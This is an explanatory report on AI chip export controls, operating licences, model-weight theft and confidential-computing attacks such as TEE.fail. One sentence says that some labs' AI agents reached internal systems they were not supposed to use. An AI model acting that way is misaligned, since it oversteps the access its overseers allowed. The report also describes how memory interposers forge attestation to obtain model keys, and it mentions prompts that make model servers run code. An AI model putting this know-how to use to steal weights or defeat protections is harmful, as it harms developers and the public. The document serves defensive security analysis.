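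A prototype of the guarantee processor was under construction in August 2024. Its builders used off-the-shelf parts and aimed to keep the cost below $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They intended the prototype to give other researchers something to improve, not to meet all the security requirements. The tamper-proof enclosure is the harder part, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

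Embedded off-switches are still only a design, and Petrie reports no test chip. He takes his size figures from published circuits that other engineers designed for other purposes. The low transistor count is believable, but nobody has shown that thousands of blocks can fit among a GPU's other circuits without slowing it down, or that the blocks rarely fail. Petrie acknowledges that they could complicate the chip's physical design and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

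### The dispute over backdoors

In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20, a chip with reduced performance that it had designed for the Chinese market. They suspected that it contained a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get in. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a reader, David Leppik, wrote that remote management technology in a Chinese server farm that blocks outside connections would either do nothing or disable the chip entirely, depending on how its makers had set it up to fail. An operating licence would disable the chip, so blocking connections would not protect the buyer from it.

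Nvidia denied the accusation and rejected such controls altogether. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip from the US National Security Agency that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argues that the government's access destroyed users' trust.

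Parts of Nvidia's case do not apply to operating licences. The company objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", but a buyer would know about the licence, and no command would have to reach the chip. Nvidia also lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the machines that use its GPUs. Most of these would be unaffected, because CNAS wants licences mainly on specialised data-centre chips. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is also imperfect, because that chip exposed people's messages, while a licence doesn't require the issuer to see any data.

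Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is more convincing. The security of today's chips already depends on their maker's signing keys, since a thief could use them to sign malicious firmware. But a licensed chip would also eventually stop working if the issuer went bankrupt, lost its keys or withheld licences to punish the owner, whereas today's chips keep running without any action from their maker. Petrie accepts that licensed chips would be permanently useless if an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuer's keys, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

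Longer licences make outages less harmful. If hackers took the issuer's servers offline for a week, most owners with six-month licences wouldn't notice. With Petrie's blocks, any chip that lost power that week would stay off unless the issuer had another way to deliver licences. But a six-month licence also lets a smuggled chip run for months, so a regulator would have to decide how much smuggling to tolerate in return for reliability.

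Licence requests could also leak data. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers with each request, and notes that this might worry data-centre operators who keep their machines off the internet. If somebody had sabotaged the chips to hide stolen data in those numbers, a hundred thousand chips that renewed daily could leak a gigabyte a day. At that rate, leaking the 229-gigabyte weights of MiniMax-M2.7 would take less than eight months.

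To address the fear of hidden functions, Petrie and colleagues want to publish all the hardware and software of the guarantee processor so that anyone can audit it. The processor would never report to anyone without the owner's permission, and nobody could trigger the tamper response remotely, because its circuit would be separate. CNAS (2024) points to Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as proof that a built-in control can protect customers and their privacy. But unlike an iPhone's owner, who usually benefits from that control, the owner of a licensed AI chip may get nothing from the chip's control except access to the chip.

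Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a particular chip follows it. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing their circuits with the plans. This could reveal sabotage that affected the whole production run, but not necessarily changes to one shipment. China has worried about such changes. The United States approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies on terms that meant the chips would pass through American territory first, which raised concerns about tampering, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Beijing may have had other motives, since the US commerce secretary said it was blocking the purchases to protect China's chip industry.

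Supporters would divide the power to issue licences so that no single government could abuse it. Foster proposes giving key shares to six countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, so that any four could issue a licence together. He says the rest of the free world would not accept Donald Trump deciding alone who may run AI chips. The system could lose two countries, for example Taiwan in an attack, and still work. But any three could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If two signatures were enough, five countries would have to refuse, but a thief would need to steal only two shares. No threshold protects fully against both refusal and theft, and no arrangement among these six countries would reassure China, which is not one of them.

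Limiting what the issuer can switch off is a stronger safeguard. Petrie and colleagues suggest that every chip could return permanently to a basic set of rules that nobody can revoke. These rules might restrict only how many chips can work together. A company with a few servers could then ignore the licensing system, even if a hostile government controlled the licences. Smugglers would also benefit, because they could still sell to small buyers, but nobody could use those chips to build the huge clusters that export controls are mainly meant to prevent.

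These safeguards would make a licence much less dangerous than the kill switch Nvidia describes, but the owner would still depend on the issuer. Licences are easiest to justify for large clusters in countries that the United States only partly trusts, which might otherwise get no chips. CNAS argues that licences could allow narrower export controls, which would let American companies sell more. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends looser export rules for chips with built-in security features, but not for sales to China or Russia, where owners might defeat those features.

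### Foster's licence bill

Foster has wanted to require licences since at least May 2025. He originally planned for regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Licensing was the more technically complex part of the plan. The Chip Security Act, which he and others introduced that month, required location checks but only a study of licences.

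In November 2026, Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licences for advanced GPUs and require each chip to verify its licence before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has not yet published the text, so it is unclear who would issue the licences and whether the rule would cover chips already in use.

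His talk suggests that he wants licences to do more than stop smuggling. He expects governments to require reports on how companies use large numbers of chips, and sees each licence renewal as a chance to enforce this. His example was Elon Musk refusing to report, which implies that American companies would need licences too. In the long term, he wants AI safety conferences to negotiate the conditions for a licence. This would give international agreements on AI a means of enforcement they now lack. It would also give governments power over every large AI developer, which many opponents of kill switches fear.

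Foster's position on tracking has gained political support. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Licences will probably meet more resistance, because Nvidia has publicly opposed giving anyone else the power to turn off its customers' chips.

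## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Operating licences would mainly restrain people who want to run thousands of AI chips together. A thief who steals a trained model can skip the training and run the model on a server or two. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

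Removing a model's safeguards is cheap too. Jeffrey Ladish, who was then running the non-profit Palisade Research and had worked on Anthropic's security team, said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his group had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

Developers have lost control of weights before. RAND points to a Meta model that leaked online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

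### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They used these interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. Most have worked in real attacks on other targets. The researchers included a few with no public evidence of use, either because several experts said they knew of secret cases or because most experts who commented on the method thought it would soon be practical.

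The 38 methods fall into nine categories, four of which are ordinary hacking. An attacker can exploit a software flaw to run their own code on the company's machines. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. An attacker can also log in as somebody else. The hacking group Lapsus$ got into Nvidia in 2022 by deceiving people, according to Ladish, and took source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. An attacker can also target the login system itself, for example through a hidden backdoor, or avoid it by finding a copy of the weights that somebody made for an experiment and forgot to protect.

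A fifth category covers attacks specific to AI. An attacker might write a prompt that makes the model's server execute code, plant malicious code in a machine-learning library that the company uses, or use the model's answers to copy it. Most of the experts agreed that nobody knows how well these attacks would work.

The other four categories rely on special equipment, physical access, suppliers or people. Computers give off faint signals as they work, and an attacker with the right equipment can sometimes extract data from them. Physical attacks range from armed break-ins to plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Suppliers are often easier targets than the company itself. Chinese hackers obtained plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies in the project and working their way to the others. A spy agency can also bribe or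 blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired.

RAND asked the experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation using each method would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. They scored each method for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight methods got the lowest score for every attacker below the level of a state, so a company that has only faced criminals may never have considered them.

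These scores are informed guesses, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. They largely agreed about hacking and weaker attackers, but agreed much less about states, spies and break-ins. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, since most operations by the best-resourced states never become public.

### The five security levels

RAND's five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND generally assigns a measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks.

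| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access only for staff who need it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in storage and in transit, logs of all sensitive use, tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, a programme to detect insider threats |
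| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Storage on a completely separate network, tightly restricted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

SL3 is the first security level meant to stop employees from stealing the weights. Most people who work with a model only need to query it, test it or train it further, and a program can do this for them without giving them the weights. Some of the experts said the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

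The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, so that the weights stay safe if one layer fails. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A state may know of zero-days (flaws the makers haven't discovered) in several products, and could use them to get through more than one layer at a time.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts disagreed about whether the upper levels made sense. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lower levels are based on long experience with ordinary attacks, but SL4 and SL5 are closer to untested proposals.

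AI may also be making attackers more capable. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5 found a significant leap in hacking ability, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, and the company did not release the model generally until it had stronger safeguards. RAND assumed that only states could find large numbers of zero-days. If a criminal group can do the same with a capable model, the SL3 measures will stop fewer criminals than they would have in 2024.

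### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights take longer to steal than most secrets because the file is so large. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would need about 2.2 hours to send it. If the company limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, the theft takes 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes 3.2 years, and the model will be obsolete by then.

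A thief can shorten these times by shrinking the file first. Ordinary compression, such as zip, usually saves fairly little because trained weights look almost random. Rounding the weights saves more. Storing each one in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the file and usually makes the model only slightly worse. Rounding to 2 bits does more damage, but the thief may accept a worse model.

| Limit on outgoing data | 8 bits per weight (1 TB) | 4 bits per weight (500 GB) | 2 bits per weight (250 GB) |
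|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 kB per second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 9.5 months |

Except at the lowest rates, a limit mainly gives defenders time to notice the theft. A limit of 1 MB per second would give them three to twelve days. Google and TSMC each took about a year and a half to discover that employees were copying their chip documents. In that time, a thief restricted to 10 kB per second could take nearly all of the 4-bit version.

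A limit on outgoing data also limits how many customers can use the model. Suppose each user receives 50 tokens a second, or about 200 bytes of text. A limit of 10 kB per second would allow only 50 people to use the model at once. A service with a million simultaneous users would send out 200 MB per second. At that rate, a thief who could replace the answers with pieces of a one-terabyte file of weights would have the whole file in less than an hour and a half.

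The company could instead limit each server to roughly what its own customers need. If a server sends out 20 kB of answers per second, a thief who controls it would need 1.6 years to extract the terabyte. But many servers hold the same weights, so a thief who controlled a hundred of them could take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in less than six days. The company therefore also has to check the total sent by all its servers and set alarms for servers that send data to unusual places. At SL4, RAND wants the limits built into hardware because a state's hackers might rewrite any software that enforced them.

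Developers also have to move the weights. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to its February 2026 risk report, so copies have to reach data centres that belong to several companies. At 1 MB per second, each copy of a one-terabyte model would take 11.6 days to arrive. A developer that wants to launch a model everywhere on the same day needs a much faster route. It could open that route only after several people approve, and only for encrypted files. A thief would then try to take control of the route or the people who approve its use.

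These conflicts help explain why the limits caused what RAND calls a heated debate among its experts. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal business. Others thought they would not stop thieves and would severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that both groups can be right about different machines. A research cluster that serves no customers could have a very low limit, at least on its links to the outside world, but a large public service cannot. Network limits also cannot stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a portable drive, so the higher security levels control what people carry in and out.

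### What Anthropic does, and what it leaves out

Anthropic's February report lists ten controls that protect the weights of its stronger models. The first limits the rate of outgoing data, though the company doesn't publish the limit. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights. Staff computers run only approved software, and employees log in with physical security keys, which a fake login page cannot capture. Accounts with special privileges require a new login every hour. An attacker with a stolen login should still be unable to perform sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. Anthropic had already described the data limits and two-person approval in a May 2025 report on its safeguards.

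Anthropic says these controls should stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. The claim excludes state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. These insiders are the people best placed to steal the weights, and some of them presumably work for the cloud companies that host Claude.

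Anthropic doesn't rate itself on RAND's scale, but this falls short of SL3, which is meant to protect against disgruntled employees. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its security plans, includes a proposal from February to test a system in which everyone, including researchers, would use the models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights. RAND had put that kind of restriction at SL3. Anthropic chose two other projects instead. In 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic's own documents suggest that it was still in that range in early 2026, although some of its controls are stronger.

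Anthropic's August report states that no frontier developer can currently stop state attackers who use new combinations of zero-days, according to rud.is. Anthropic knows its own systems better than its rivals', so the statement is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about OpenAI or Google. It is still believable, because no company gains customers by admitting this. Anthropic also removed the report's caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version, without saying which six. That denies attackers a list of weak points, but outsiders can't tell how complete the protection is.

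Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. It uses more and more data centres, some less secure than others, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as the company closes other ways to get at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more carefully and making distillation harder. Claude Fable 5, which is available to the public, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 and differs mainly in having broader filters, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

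In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a long list of improvements to its internal security by July 2027. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks of the kind RAND calls for at its highest security level would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and said it would soon run some models for users in isolated environments. Anthropic did not focus on giving the prototype comparable physical security, but it has since added goals for the security of its data centres.

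These plans are less binding on Anthropic than its earlier policy was. Older versions of the policy required specific controls, an approach Anthropic dropped as too rigid. The new approach makes it easier to respond to new attacks, but harder for outsiders to say that the company has broken a promise.

Laboratories also have to guard against their own AI agents, some of which have reached internal systems that they were not supposed to use.

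### Two incidents in October 2026

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, reported in October that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems. It was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers tried for several days to get in and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

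The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and workplace messages on Slack. Anthropic said the intrusion was limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems, and that Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious, according to Inc. Russia. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

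The incident is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. It fits Anthropic's account that the company separates sensitive systems from less sensitive ones, so that an intruder in the sales software cannot move directly to the weights. But Cathedral was looking for flaws to report, and Anthropic stopped it. A state could spend months on an attack, and could use the stolen messages to work out which employees to deceive or recruit.

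In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key let them use Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if the contractors had taken the weights.

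In the other October incident, the authorities arrested a Saudi citizen accused of bugging a San Francisco conference room that an OpenAI executive used, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. TechSpot reported that the suspect was an OpenAI engineer and that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

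A microphone can record someone explaining how to train a better model, even though it can't capture a terabyte of weights. Anthropic's Slack messages may have contained similar information, since they included discussions of its frontier models. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that one developer had publicly resigned from the company in September and complained that staff discussed critical work on ordinary chat services such as Slack.

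RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It identified 44 attack vectors, and the experts consulted thought that spying and exploiting careless talk were highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Limits on outgoing data hardly help, because an important idea may be short enough to pass on in one conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know a whole method. At the upper levels, a company might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication.

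A company could reasonably protect its weights and its ideas to different degrees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 security for its weights but only level 2 for its ideas because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted. Cathedral's intrusion suggests that Anthropic's protection was already uneven in this way, though not necessarily by choice.

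### Who would pay for the highest level

Ladish argued in 2024 that companies would not reach SL5 by themselves. They have good reason to protect valuable property from criminals, which might get them to SL3 or even SL4. Stopping a top state, as SL5 requires, would cost far more. Ladish guessed, with little confidence, that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He also cited a RAND estimate that the necessary research could take up to five years. The company would pay the full cost, but other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft, such as an attack with a weapon that the stolen model helped to design.

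Competition makes this worse. A company that spent a third of its budget on security would have less left for research and might fall behind rivals that spent little. The spending might also achieve nothing, because a state that wanted a frontier model could steal one from a less careful rival. Ladish concluded that governments would have to help. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) instead calls on frontier companies to commit jointly to stronger security. This would remove some of the disadvantage of going first, but only if every important competitor joined and outsiders could check that they complied.

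Anthropic's conduct gives this argument limited support. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of its isolated-network project by four and a half months and moved the staff to more ordinary improvements. It may have been avoiding the expensive part, but the decision also fits the advice of RAND's researchers, who recommend that companies complete one security level before investing heavily in the next. An isolated network is of little use if an attacker can get in by tricking an employee.

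One objection to aiming for SL5 is that the main burden would be lost time, which a government can't simply refund. Researchers who need permission for each transfer, and can't take data out of a room, will run fewer experiments. A careful laboratory might then lose its lead to a careless one, perhaps in another country, and the most capable model would end up with less protection than before. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how much time would be lost. Good interfaces would reduce the delay by letting researchers run tests without copying the weights. The companies can measure the remaining delay with prototypes like Anthropic's, but until they publish the results, neither side has much evidence.

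Other critics doubt that the secret would last anyway. Hundreds of employees may know how a model works, and they talk to colleagues, give presentations and change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, in two years anyone who knew the new methods could match today's model with an eighth of the computing power, without stealing its weights.

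This is a good argument against expecting weight security to preserve a lead for many years, but weights are still worth stealing. A government that cannot buy enough AI chips for a training run could use stolen weights instead, whereas a stolen method would only help it do more with the chips it had. A country therefore gains more from stealing weights when the export controls on it work better.

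Security spending can help even if a company doesn't reach SL5. Whenever a state uses a zero-day, the flaw may be discovered and fixed, and finding a replacement can cost millions of dollars, so even the best-equipped states are selective about their targets. Stronger defences might make a minor model too expensive to steal. They would be less likely to protect the world's best model, which a rival state may want at almost any price.

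This security is irrelevant for models whose developers publish the weights. RAND leaves them out of its report because protecting one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. According to rud.is, the open model GLM-5.3 is as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. That is probably too generous, since open models generally trail the best closed ones by some months, but a lag that short still means stolen weights quickly lose much of their value. If the gap were six months, a thief limited to 10 kB per second would have copied about a sixth of a one-terabyte file by the time an equally good model was free to download.

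## Encrypting models while they run, and the TEE.fail attack

A developer can encrypt model weights on disk and in transit between data centres. But an ordinary server holds them unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and a hacker with administrator access can copy them from there. Some methods can calculate with numbers that stay encrypted, but Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) note in *Confidential LLM Inference* that these can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary calculation and take minutes to run even a simple image classifier.

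Confidential computing is a much faster way to protect the weights while the model runs. Nvidia has offered it on data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, but a GPU cannot provide it alone. The server's CPU also has to run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the rest of the server cannot read. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

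### From the disk to the GPU

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on an H100. The weights take roughly the following path.

1. The weights arrive as an encrypted file. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU encrypts everything that this machine writes to memory, using a key that exists only while the machine runs.
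2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and blocks the rest of the server from a protected region of its own memory. Nvidia's software in the virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU agree on secret keys for the data they will exchange.
3. The CPU and the GPU each produce an attestation report, and a verifier checks both.
4. If both reports pass, a server called a key broker sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights, as Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains.
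5. The virtual machine decrypts the file. The GPU cannot read the machine's private memory, so the machine encrypts the weights again with the keys from step 2 and leaves them in a shared area called a bounce buffer.
6. The GPU collects the weights, decrypts them, checks that nobody has altered them and stores them in its protected region.

Until step 4, the server has the encrypted file but not the key. After that, the model's security depends on whether the verifier assessed the machine correctly.

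Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they are, while Gu and colleagues write that the GPU has to hold them unencrypted. Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), fits the second account better. It mentions keys for "GPU memories" once, but describes only how the GPU encrypts data on its way in and out. The difference matters less than it may seem, because the GPU's memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor, and opening the package to probe it has a high chance of destroying the chip. The CPU's memory, by contrast, consists of modules that a technician can pull out by hand.

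### What Hopper leaves open

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tested how well an H100 blocks access from the rest of the server. They tried to read about four million addresses in the GPU's control area. In ordinary mode, about 8% returned data. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02%. The researchers don't know what those 1,042 addresses do because Nvidia doesn't publish the details. They asked the company to explain.

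The researchers also found some leaks, which they reported to Nvidia. The server's operator can see labels attached to some of the commands that go to the GPU, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing those labels. The time that some transfers take also hints at their size. None of these leaks exposed any weights. The researchers' results are encouraging for the parts they could examine, but they could not assess the route that ordinary AI programs use to send data to the GPU, because it runs through Nvidia software whose code is secret.

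Hopper has a larger gap when a model needs several GPUs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 229 billion weights, such as MiniMax-M2.7, needs at least three H100s if each weight takes one byte. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that this traffic is unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, and Nvidia says it left out the encryption to improve performance. An attacker would have to tap the links inside the server and would mostly see the intermediate results of the model's calculations, which can reveal something about users' data but are much less useful than the weights.

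Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. It also supports a faster method that replaces the bounce buffer with a direct encrypted connection, if the CPU also supports it. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this as a future option in August 2025. Asad and Grunseid still could not use it in June 2026 because the hardware and driver support had not shipped for their system. The newer Vera Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs.

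### What the protection costs

Encrypting the traffic takes time, but Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal speed.

| Test | GPU | Work | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Answering users | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Answering users, tuned software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | Answering users, standard software | 30–40% |
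| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Nvidia | B300 (Blackwell) | Answering users | 1–7.5% |

Nvidia's headline understates the performance loss. The company published results for 14 combinations of workload and number of users, and only two showed a loss of 2% or less. The average loss was about 4%.

The 30–40% penalty comes mainly from waiting. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test with standard software, the CPU sent about 185 commands per step of text generation. The delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, which cut output by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands. Some standard software also stops after every token to copy it back to the CPU, and copying in the background removes another large delay.

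Better software doesn't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. The slowdown is small when a model generates long answers and larger when it processes a long prompt and generates a short answer. In training, where GPUs exchange data constantly, NVLink encryption accounts for the entire 10–13% slowdown, which would add three or four days to a month-long run.

That figure covers only eight GPUs in one server. Large training clusters also send data directly from the GPUs in one server to those in another, and confidential mode blocked these direct transfers on the system Asad and Grunseid tested. They did not measure the effect. A frontier training run on 100,000 GPUs would probably lose more than 13%, but nobody has published a figure.

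When a model is answering users, the performance loss from encryption is small enough to be worth accepting. Nvidia benefits from reports of a small loss, and presumably so does Asad and Grunseid's employer, Confidential.ai, but Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich also found a loss of less than 10% on older chips. A service that runs on 10,000 GPUs would need about 400 more to make up for a 4% loss. Those GPUs would be expensive, but they would cost much less than training a frontier model.

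### How TEE.fail works

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server, to record the data passing through it. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, and concluded that a hobbyist could do the same.

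The interposer sees only encrypted data, and the researchers exploited the fact that the encryption is deterministic, without breaking it. If the CPU writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same both times, so an observer can tell that the data matches without being able to read it.

An observer can use the encrypted data to recover a private signing key. To produce a signature, the CPU repeatedly looks up values in a small table, in an order that depends on a secret number. The observer records the encrypted version of each table entry and matches each lookup to its entry. The order of the matches reveals the secret number, which the observer can use to calculate the private key. The attack required observing only one signature.

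Good encryption normally prevents this by mixing a new number into every message, so that identical messages look different once encrypted. Nvidia does this on the connection between the CPU and GPU. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers had stronger safeguards too, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up those safeguards on servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte.

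### Whose keys leaked

Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. Each processor has a Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies and which is used to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. The researchers took this key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. They could then sign a report stating that any software was running under Intel's protection, even on a machine with no protection.

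On an AMD server, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. This is serious for the program's owner but doesn't allow anyone to forge AMD's attestation reports. TEE.fail did not extract any key from an Nvidia GPU, so the attack does not break location checks that rely on the GPU's own key.

Nvidia's attestation fails anyway, because it depends on the CPU. A GPU's report proves only that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere. The verifier relies on the CPU's report to confirm that the program requesting the key is inside a protected virtual machine and is using that GPU. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can therefore present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine.

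Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs under Intel's protection. They ran an unprotected AI chat program that still passed Nvidia's attestation. If a model's owner relied on the same checks, the verifier would approve the attacker's machine at step 3 above, and the key broker would send that machine the key to the weights at step 4. The attacker would not need to open the GPU or record any of its traffic.

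To extract a key, the attacker needs control of the server's operating system and enough physical access to fit the interposer. An attacker could get both by buying an Intel server, then extract its key and use the key to impersonate a protected machine elsewhere.

The same problem affects the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that OPAQUE released in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). Under the standard, a broker releases a model's key only to hardware that meets the developer's conditions, and the developer can later withdraw access. OPAQUE tested the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The standard's checks cannot distinguish a real protected machine's signature from one made with a stolen key, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this.

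### Attacks before and after

TEE.fail extended an attack called WireTap, which had worked only on older Intel servers with the previous generation of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected by the newer attack. Intel says another early attack, Battering RAM, used an interposer to redirect memory traffic and gain access to protected data.

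In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made the hardware smaller and the attack harder to notice. The TEE.fail researchers had to slow the server's memory so that their old recording equipment could keep up. The DDRop board works at full speed, takes minutes to install and costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

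In this attack, the board makes the memory discard something the CPU has just written, rather than recording data. When the CPU reads that location again, it gets the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and it cannot tell that they are out of date. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to forge attestation reports and switch a confidential virtual machine into a debug mode. The effect on AMD machines was more limited.

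AMD has had more trouble with software-only attacks. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a dishonest cloud operator read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. That September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack with much the same results. These attacks are in one way more worrying than TEE.fail, since the operator can run them on many servers without sending anyone to open the cases. But AMD could at least fix Fabricked with firmware updates, which it has released, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

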